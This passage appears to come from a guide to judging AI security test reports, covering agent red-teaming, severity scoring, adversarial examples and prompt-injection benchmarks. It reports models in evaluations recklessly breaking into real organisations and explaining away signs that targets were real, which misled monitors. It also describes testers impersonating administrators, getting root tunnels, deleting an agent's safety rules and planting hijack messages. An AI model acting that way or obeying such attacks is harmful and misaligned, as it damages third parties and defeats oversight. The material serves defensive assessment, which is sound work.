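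The fourth failure was that passwords and access keys were stored in plain text where the agent could read them. The network limit did not solve this, because the testers gradually coaxed agents into revealing the secrets in the chat. An assessor should therefore be wary of a report that lists the network limit as the fix for stolen credentials.

The defence NVIDIA's testers met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. They got past it on several systems, often by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. One agent then wrote and ran a program that gave them a direct connection.

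These attack paths are real and show which repairs matter, but they don't show how common the failures are. NVIDIA describes what it typically saw "when an agent proved exploitable", so its list covers only the agents that failed. A customer can't use it to estimate how likely the mail assistant is to expose its keys, but has good reason to ask the vendor about all four.

### From a chat window to control of the backend

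The law firm's article on Mondaq describes one attack, from start to finish, on an assistant sold to consumers for everyday personal and business tasks. The testers had access only to its chat interface, which any user could open.

The testers first found that the agent would run commands in its own environment on request, which was close to intended behavior. They then asked it to help them connect to that environment from outside. The agent lacked the administrator rights needed for one method, so it tried several services that open tunnels between networks, fixing errors as it went. It eventually gave the testers a terminal with root access (full administrative control) inside its private container, a walled-off section of a cloud machine.

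Inside, the testers found the agent's identity and safety rules in ordinary text files that the agent's own account could change. After they deleted the rules, the agent became more willing to help plan attacks. On their instructions, it scanned the surrounding network, audited the container's security and wrote a multi-step plan for breaking out further. The testers also collected internal credentials, private keys and a map of the internal network.

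The testers did not carry out the plan, and the firm says the finding was that the agent would write it. That was careful, but it leaves the later steps less certain than the earlier ones. The testers demonstrated the terminal and the rewritten rules, while the plan may or may not have worked. In a last step, they had the agent write a message with hidden instructions designed to hijack another user's agent, which the firm presents as a proof of concept. A careful report would rate these findings separately, because control of one user's container is a much smaller problem for the vendor's other customers than a message that spreads from one agent to the next.

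The firm's list of recurring weaknesses is similar to NVIDIA's, although the two teams worked separately. Both found safety rules that existed only as instructions to the model, tools that could do more than the job required, and poorly protected secrets. The firm adds that the agent helped the attacker by trying to get around each blocked path. An assessor of an agent that works without supervision should therefore check what it does when an action is blocked.

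Neither account allows a comparison between products, because the teams chose their own methods and the systems had different tools and defences. A product with ten findings may have had better testers than one with two.

### Rating how serious a finding is

Testers usually rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores it from 0 to 10. The score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires and how much it harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Customers use the scores to set repair deadlines, which might be only days for a "critical" flaw.

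CVSS suits AI findings poorly for two reasons. First, the harm depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. In OWASP's example, a SQL injection flaw scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool but is far worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor. Second, an attack on a model may work only some of the time, whereas CVSS was built for flaws that an attacker either can or cannot exploit.

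OWASP's proposed remedy is a separate score for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced. It starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the distance that remains to 10:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor marks 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, its tools, its reliance on natural language, its use of context, the variability of its behaviour, how hard its decisions are to trace, its memory, its ability to switch identities, its links to other agents and its ability to modify itself. T is 1 if attackers have exploited the flaw in the wild, 0.97 if there is a working demonstration and 0.5 if the flaw is purely theoretical. M multiplies the score by 0.83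 for partial mitigations and 0.67 for strong ones, but stays at 1 unless the assessor can demonstrate that the mitigations work.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 (low). The ten factors add up to 6.5, so the increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1 (high). OWASP concludes that when the increase is larger than the original score, the organisation should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw.

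The table gives three of OWASP's examples. The last column applies the formula with strong mitigations.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS, no mitigation | AIVSS, strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider makes an agent misuse its tools to infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 (critical) | 6.6 (medium) |
| Insider poisons an agent's stored knowledge | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 (high) | 5.9 (medium) |
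| Attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 (high) | 4.7 (medium) |

The scheme captures something CVSS misses, but it has weaknesses as evidence. If the assessor judges mitigations to be strong, the score cannot exceed 6.7, so that one judgement limits even the most severe finding to a medium rating. OWASP calls the 0.67 figure provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report results. Small differences in judgement can also change a rating. In the third example, marking one factor half a point lower would have reduced the score to 6.7 and the rating to medium.

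Without mitigation, all ten of OWASP's examples are rated high or critical, though four of them had low or medium CVSS scores. These ratings may be fair for dangerous agents, but they give an organisation less help in deciding what to fix first. The formula also leaves out the success rate the testers measured, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries can get the same score as one that works every time.

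OWASP warns against averaging the scores and against ranking findings within the same severity band. The scores are ordinal, so the distance from 5 to 6 need not equal the distance from 9 to 10. If a vendor advertises an average score across its findings, that number therefore has no clear meaning. A severity rating is most useful when the report also shows the attack path, the factor marks and the evidence for any mitigation, so that the assessor can redo the calculation.

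### Cobalt's figures on high-risk findings

Cobalt has the broadest data on what such tests find, drawn from its own penetration tests for more than 2,700 organisations and analysed by an outside firm, the Cyentia Institute. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, an April 2026 press release for Cobalt's annual report, states that its testers rated 32% of findings in AI applications as high risk, against 12% of all findings. The ratio of about 2.7 has held for two years. Cobalt also reports that customers fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI findings.

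The outside analysis is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the data still come from Cobalt, which sells these tests and benefits if AI applications look dangerous. Its customers chose to pay for a test, so they are not a random sample of organisations that run AI, and they may have submitted the applications that worried them most.

The percentage is also a share of findings, not of applications. Suppose a test of a conventional website produces 25 findings, three of them high risk, and a test of an AI application produces six, two of them high risk. The shares are 12% and 33%, yet the website has more high-risk flaws. The 32% shows only that Cobalt's testers rate their findings as serious much more often in AI applications than elsewhere, and part of that gap could come from how they rate unfamiliar flaws. It doesn't give the chance that the next AI application will have a high-risk flaw.

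### Testing without harming anyone

Testers attack systems that hold real data and connect to other people's machines. A vendor can authorise an attack on its own mail assistant, but it can't give permission for the company that supplies its model or the strangers whose addresses appear in the mailbox. A sensible test uses invented mail and allows outgoing messages only to addresses the testers own. Testers log their actions, which helps them undo any changes afterwards.

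In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed what can happen when isolation fails during tests of how well its models could hack. These were not penetration tests of a product, but penetration tests carry the same risk now that testers use AI agents to attack, as CodeWall did against McKinsey's Lilli.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed a mistake in tests where models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's machine. An outside partner's test environment was accidentally connected to the internet, but the prompts told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where to look. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations.

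In one of three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

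Anthropic's first search of its records missed a set of runs, and a fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which it could do only because it had kept them, and found no further case as serious. The missed runs also show assessors that the value of a log review depends on which logs the reviewers included.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by pursuing the task recklessly and explaining away signs that the systems were real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

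Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules the company now asks outside testers to follow. Testers should verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and confirm that the task is solvable, since an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. The prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope, and should phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat real machines as simulated.

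Finally, a monitor should follow each run in real time and end it if the agent leaves the agreed scope. The monitor needs to see the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Anthropic tried out new monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards, and these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too.

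## Robustness tests with altered inputs

Many AI systems only classify or score their inputs, without writing text or calling tools. A malware scanner labels each attachment that reaches the mail assistant as safe or harmful, a bank's fraud detector scores every card payment for risk, and a car's camera software detects stop signs. Speech recognisers and models that monitor factory sensors do similar work. Most of these systems don't take instructions, so prompt injection rarely applies to them, but an attacker can still make them give a wrong answer.

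### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model mislabels it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A malware author might get a program past a scanner by repeatedly altering parts that don't affect what the program does. To test for evasion, testers take inputs that the model labels correctly, alter them within fixed limits and count how many the model then gets wrong.

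The limits on alterations should match what a real attacker can change. Altered malware still has to work, and someone who attacks a speech recogniser through a loudspeaker has to cope with the echo in the room. A fraudster can choose the amount and timing of a payment but can't rewrite the cardholder's past spending. A tester who alters fields that no fraudster can reach learns little about how well the system resists fraud.

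In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data that trains the model. If a developer retrains a file scanner every week on files that users have marked as safe, an attacker can mark harmful files as safe. This can lower the model's overall accuracy or create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Testers train one copy of the model on clean data and others on data with a known share of tampered examples, such as 0.1% and 1%. They compare the copies' accuracy on ordinary inputs and measure how often the trigger works. The test requires access to the training process, so a customer can't run it on a finished product and usually has to rely on the vendor's records of where the data came from and who could change it.

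Extraction means copying a model by sending it many queries and training a new model on the answers. Testers fix the number of queries, build the copy and report how often it agrees with the original on new inputs. They should also record whether the vendor's rate limits or monitoring interfered. Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat extraction as a threat to confidentiality, and evasion and poisoning as threats to integrity. Extraction can lead to evasion, because an attacker can test inputs privately on the copy and then try the successful ones on the original.

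Researchers have published thousands of papers on evading image-recognition systems. This work shows how to measure robustness and how easily the measurements can mislead.

### Measuring accuracy under attack

The tester first chooses a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A computer stores a colour image as numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. A common budget in research, 8/255, lets the attacker change every number by up to 8, which most people would hardly notice. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ budget because it limits how much any single number can change. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few numbers a lot or many numbers a little.

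Next, the tester searches for the worst image within the budget. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the usual method, projected gradient descent. It relies on a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and on the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each of the image's numbers. The tester

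1. starts from a random image within the budget,
2. computes the gradient,
3. moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss,
4. pulls back any number that has left the budget, and
5. repeats this, sometimes a thousand times.

Each round computes x′ = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L)), where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient and Proj pulls the result back into the allowed range. The tester needs full access to the model, called white-box access, to compute the gradient.

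Finally, the tester reports two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly, and accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after the search. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the model's robustness, since a better search might find errors that this one missed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one model at a budget of 8/255 kept 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step search but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. A vendor could therefore report a score almost nine percentage points higher by choosing the weaker test, so an assessor needs to know the attack and the budget as well as the score.

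### How published defences fell

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's developers had claimed that it could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence left the gradient missing, random or useless. An attacker's gradient-based search then fails, even though misleading images still exist within the permitted amount of change.

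One kind of defence cleaned each image before classifying it, using a step that had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as normal but treated the image as unchanged by it when computing the gradient. This approximation was good enough to guide the search. With this and similar techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the budgets that the defenders had chosen. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of them, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right label for the altered images. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy under attack.

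Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an assessor can look for in a test report:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero.
- Random guessing finds misleading inputs that the search missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

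Each sign suggests that the search failed, which is a different thing from the model resisting it.

Defenders responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on how the defence responds. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried and used only known techniques. Many defenders had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. The teams behind 12 of the 13 defences accepted the results, and the other team did not reply.

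Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. It does show that a report's claim to have tested against adaptive attacks guarantees very little. They concluded that no automatic attack can replace a person who studies the particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that language-model researchers had largely overlooked this lesson.

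### Leading scores on RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack. Its organisers worry that defenders will tune their models to that one set of attacks, so their paper, *RobustBench*, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The site therefore shows a "best known" accuracy next to the AutoAttack score.

The table gives the leading results in 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The CIFAR-10 figures date from April. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July comparison of hardened models with ordinary ones.

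| Images | Budget (ℓ∞) | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary model | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Leader | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every image wrong under attack. Adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack from 44.04% for a 2018 model to 73.71% for the model now at the top of the leaderboard, which still fails on more than a quarter of the images. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

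Some of these scores have already fallen. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model, which uses the MeanSparse method, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have come first, but an attack aimed at its design cut the score to 73.10%. According to RobustBench, the same method's score on CIFAR-100 fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be a little too high.

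Hardening a model also makes it less accurate on unaltered images, which a buyer will notice in everyday use. Bunzel found that the 30 hardened ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these images than ordinary models with the same architecture.

The scores also depend on the kind of budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) found that, for ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, the worst accuracy across several kinds of budget was on average 23.5 points lower than the accuracy under a single kind. The leader's 73.71% therefore applies only to changes of up to 8/255 per number, and the model's accuracy under other small changes could be much lower.

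### Certified robustness

An attack can only lower the estimate of a model's robustness, while a certificate sets a minimum by proving that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images for which a checking program finds such a proof. It can't exceed accuracy under attack. One small model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two, a range of less than half a point. This evidence is unusually strong, but the model is rather poor, with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

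Proofs of this kind are hard to obtain for large models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way round the difficulty. Their system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and asks the classifier to label them all. The commonest label wins. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every change to the image whose ℓ2 size is below

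R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, when each number in the image runs from 0 to 1.

The formula follows from how far an attacker can move the vote. Changing the image by r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the winner's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), where Φ turns a position back into a probability. In the example, both reach 50% when r is 0.64, so the winner keeps its lead under any smaller change.

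The certificate guarantees that the answer won't change, but the answer can still be wrong. It also applies only to the system that takes the vote, so it no longer holds if a vendor runs the same classifier once without noise to save money.

In practice the guarantee is also probabilistic, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large model. Testers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower value. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the winning label, a tester who wants to be 99.9% sure has to assume a p_A of about 0.87, which reduces R from 0.64 to about 0.56. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleading and the certified R is too large. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which makes the estimate tighter but takes a lot of computation.

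A radius of 0.64 also covers only small changes. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Brightening all of them by one step out of 255 is a change of about 1.5, and turning one black pixel white is a change of about 1.7, so both fall outside the certificate. The model may well classify both images correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it, and it certainly doesn't cover a sticker, fog or snow. It applies even less to a reworded email, because replacing a word is not a small change in brightness.

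An attacker can break a certified defence with changes that are larger than the certified radius but that people don't notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues as an example. The attack makes changes smooth enough to look natural, and the system then issues a certificate for the wrong label. The certificate is mathematically correct, since images close to the altered one get the same wrong label.

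### Uploaded pictures and real cameras

How well small-perturbation scores predict attacks on a real product depends largely on whether the attacker can give the system an exact file. For example, someone who uploads a picture can set the value of every pixel.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested altered pictures on commercial services, with changes mostly within 8/255. They had no access to the services' models, so they designed the pictures on public models and relied on them also working on the commercial ones. In one test, they altered photographs of ten celebrities to make each pass for each of the other nine, which produced 90 pictures. Four commercial models that were current in the spring failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the intended celebrity in 22% to 54%. In another test, two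 commercial filters for explicit images flagged all ten originals but none of the 100 altered versions.

Zhang and colleagues chose their pictures by hand, so these rates aren't representative of pictures in general. But the researchers used a basic, decade-old technique, and a real attacker could try many versions privately before using one. Small perturbations are therefore a realistic threat to a service that accepts uploads. The commercial models aren't on the leaderboard, so it is unknown whether a leaderboard score would have predicted these failures.

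An attacker who has to go through a camera has less control over the picture, because distance, angle and light all change it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented in 2025) tested stickers from published attacks on real stop signs and speed-limit signs, using four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, so the success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, one function in one car failed every time, so the low average does not show that this car is safe.

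Wang and colleagues think the main reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A sticker meant to hide a sign therefore has to work every time the car might detect the sign. If the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign and the sticker works 90% of the time at each, the sign stays hidden on only 12% of approaches. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so a 10% chance at each of the 20 points gives it an 88% chance overall. Testing the image model alone can therefore greatly overstate how well hiding attacks work and understate how well fake signs work. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar finding that attacks that make the detector miss more than 70% of objects can leave the car's driving unaffected.

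Physical attackers also have no reason to stay within 8/255. They can change a small area completely, as in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), where paper bars covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four standard image models each classified photographs of the sign from four distances and were right in 6 of 16 cases. With the proposed defence, they were right in 12. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers tested only one sign and did not design the bars to beat the defence.

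Other attacks make larger changes to what the camera sees. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. A classifier's score at 8/255 is little evidence of resistance to this attack, because the stripes are plainly visible and the error is in the distance, not the label. An assessor of a product with a camera should ask for tests of the complete system with changes that someone could make on the street.

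Newer driving models also read text, which makes prompt injection possible. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes a study in which signs with misleading instructions changed the decisions of the driving model DriveLM in 81.8% of tests. One sign made it choose to turn left while pedestrians were crossing. Ismail's (2026) *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* reports that the researchers used simulations and a miniature robotic car, and that existing self-driving cars are not necessarily at risk yet. The signs used ordinary, legible words, so a tester would need to vary their wording as well as their appearance.

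## Prompt-injection tests with a fixed set of attacks

Tests with altered images can limit the attacker to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, but no similar numerical limit exists for what a stranger can write in an email. Testers usually use a list of hostile texts instead, many of which have fooled some model before. They run the whole list against the system and count the successful attacks. This is a static test, meaning the testers finished the list before they saw the defence. It takes few resources and is easy to repeat, and the leading AI developers publish scores from such tests when they release a model.

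### How the test runs

Many of these tests follow the pattern of AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 tasks that a user might give an agent, such as paying a bill. Each setting also has a list of attacker goals, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

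For each case, a test program

1. sets up a fresh copy of the setting with invented mail, payments or bookings,
2. puts a stored hostile text where an outsider could have put it, for example in the description of an incoming payment,
3. gives the agent the user's task and lets it call tools until it finishes, and
4. inspects the result to see whether the user's task got done and whether the attacker's goal came about.

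The checker in step 4 is ordinary code. In the bank, it looks for a transfer to the attacker's account and ignores the model's explanation of its actions. This makes the verdict fast and repeatable, but the checker catches only the outcomes its author foresaw. For example, a checker that searches only the mail assistant's log of outgoing mail will record the attack as failed if the assistant leaks the secret in a calendar invitation.

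Scanners run simpler tests. garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, sends a model many stored texts and searches the replies, usually without giving the model a task or any tools. In one garak result published by AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b passed 253 of 256 trials (98.8%) of an attack that tries to hijack a long prompt. The scanner judged each trial by looking for a particular string in the reply. Such a scan can expose a badly prepared model, but whether a model prints a phrase is little evidence of whether it would forward someone's email on an attacker's instruction.

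### Three scores

The checkers' verdicts produce three scores:

- The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker's goal came about. Testers also count it per scenario, as the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, which is usually much higher.
- Usefulness without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of runs with planted text in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.

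An agent that refuses every request is never hijacked, so the attack success rate means little without the other two scores. The table shows invented results for three versions of the mail assistant.

| Version | Attack success rate | Usefulness without attack | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work when it meets suspicious text | 1% | 90% | 5% |
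| Disregards planted orders and carries on | 3% | 90% | 86% |

A buyer who saw only the attack success rate would choose the version that does nothing. The version that stops work looks almost as safe, but a stranger could disable it repeatedly, each time with one suspicious email. A company with very sensitive correspondence might still prefer it. The buyer needs all three scores to choose between the versions.

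A low attack success rate can also result from a model's lack of ability. Debenedetti and colleagues found that models that were better at ordinary tasks tended to be easier to hijack, because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task as well.

Reco, a security vendor, tested two Anthropic models that reached nearly the same safety score in different ways. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time. When Opus 4.8 noticed a planted instruction, it pointed it out and explained why it was declining. The difference affects security as well as convenience, because an employee who gets a blank summary does not learn that someone is attacking the mailbox.

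Anthropic and OpenAI publish only attack success rates for the benchmarks described below. Their models' high scores on other tests show that the models don't refuse every task, but not how often they finish the user's task after encountering a planted instruction.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, has the most detailed public comparison of models on a fixed set of attacks. It uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic and other developers.

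The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer through its screen or uses other tools. In each one, the planted text is meant to cause harm that the user could not undo, such as leaking private data, deleting data, compromising the system or moving money. Contestants in a red-teaming competition wrote the attacks. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models, or about 40 per scenario.

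Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. The table gives the results for 15.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
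| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate for one attempt against Sol was higher than the rate for fifteen attempts against Opus 5.

Sol's failures also appear to cluster in certain scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵), but the measured figure is 20%. This would happen if most scenarios resisted repeated attacks and a minority failed fairly easily, so that extra attempts on the resistant ones added little. A customer whose use resembles one of the weak scenarios faces a much higher risk than the average and should ask for results by scenario.

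### Whether the comparison is fair

Anthropic ran this comparison, and its own new model came first, though the test conditions did not obviously favour it. Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and its rivals' models through their public endpoints, the interfaces that paying customers use. Those endpoints may include filters, which would have helped the rivals. Because the table may compare bare models with protected ones, customers can't use it to judge which finished product is safer.

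The origin of the attacks matters more, because attacks that people refined against one model tend to make it look worse than a model they never attacked. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable with the others, because contestants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. OpenAI acknowledges the same effect in a fixed set of jailbreaks that attackers wrote to beat earlier GPT models. It therefore expected those models to score lower than the new one.

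A developer that helps build a benchmark may also have seen the attacks, and could train on them or close variants. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so. Anthropic says the environments in a separate browser test never appear in training, but its account of the Gray Swan set includes no such statement, so an assessor should ask for one.

OpenAI's own results give some reassurance that Anthropic did not exaggerate its rival's weakness. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, which adds some from April. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% within 15 attempts on that set, worse than the 20.0% Anthropic had published.

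OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 8.5% on the larger set. This is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the two companies used different lists of attacks and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled. Sol's two scores show how much a result can change when the list and the conditions change.

### OpenAI's scores for direct and indirect attacks

OpenAI also runs its own tests, using attacks generated by its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and reports direct and indirect attacks separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes the August update that the GPT-5.6 figures come from. The October figures for GPT-6 Sol come from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. OpenAI publishes the GPT-6 results as the share of attacks that failed, and the table converts them into attack success rates.

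| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

The customer for the mail assistant is mainly worried about attacks from strangers, so the indirect column is the relevant one. A vendor that advertises "99.99% resistance to prompt injection" may be quoting the direct score. The exact model also matters, because indirect attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. A vendor that says only that its assistant "runs on GPT-6" has left out which of these models it uses.

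These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic cautions that they are not the probability of a breach in real use. An attacker can send more than one email, but a permission limit or approval step may stop an attack that has fooled the model.

OpenAI's test and Gray Swan's also rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. On OpenAI's indirect test, attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. On Gray Swan's, Sol did best, and attackers were more than twice as likely to succeed against Luna. The gaps on OpenAI's test are small, and the two companies may have tested slightly different versions. Still, a vendor looking for the most resistant of the three would choose Luna based on OpenAI's test and Sol based on Gray Swan's.

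One possible reason is that OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so its internal score partly measures resistance to an attacker used in training, whereas people wrote Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI addressed this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests by generating half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training. An assessor can ask whether a vendor's prompt-injection score also includes attacks from a source kept out of training.

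### Saturation

A test is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen within months. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, succeeded on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Attacks on some rivals succeeded as much as 92% of the time.

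By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had retired Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The benchmark no longer distinguished one Claude model from the next and was little help in comparing Claude models with other developers' models. Anthropic replaced it with the IPI benchmark, which has more varied and realistic scenarios and shows differences between models after fewer attempts. OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt-injection tests for the same reason.

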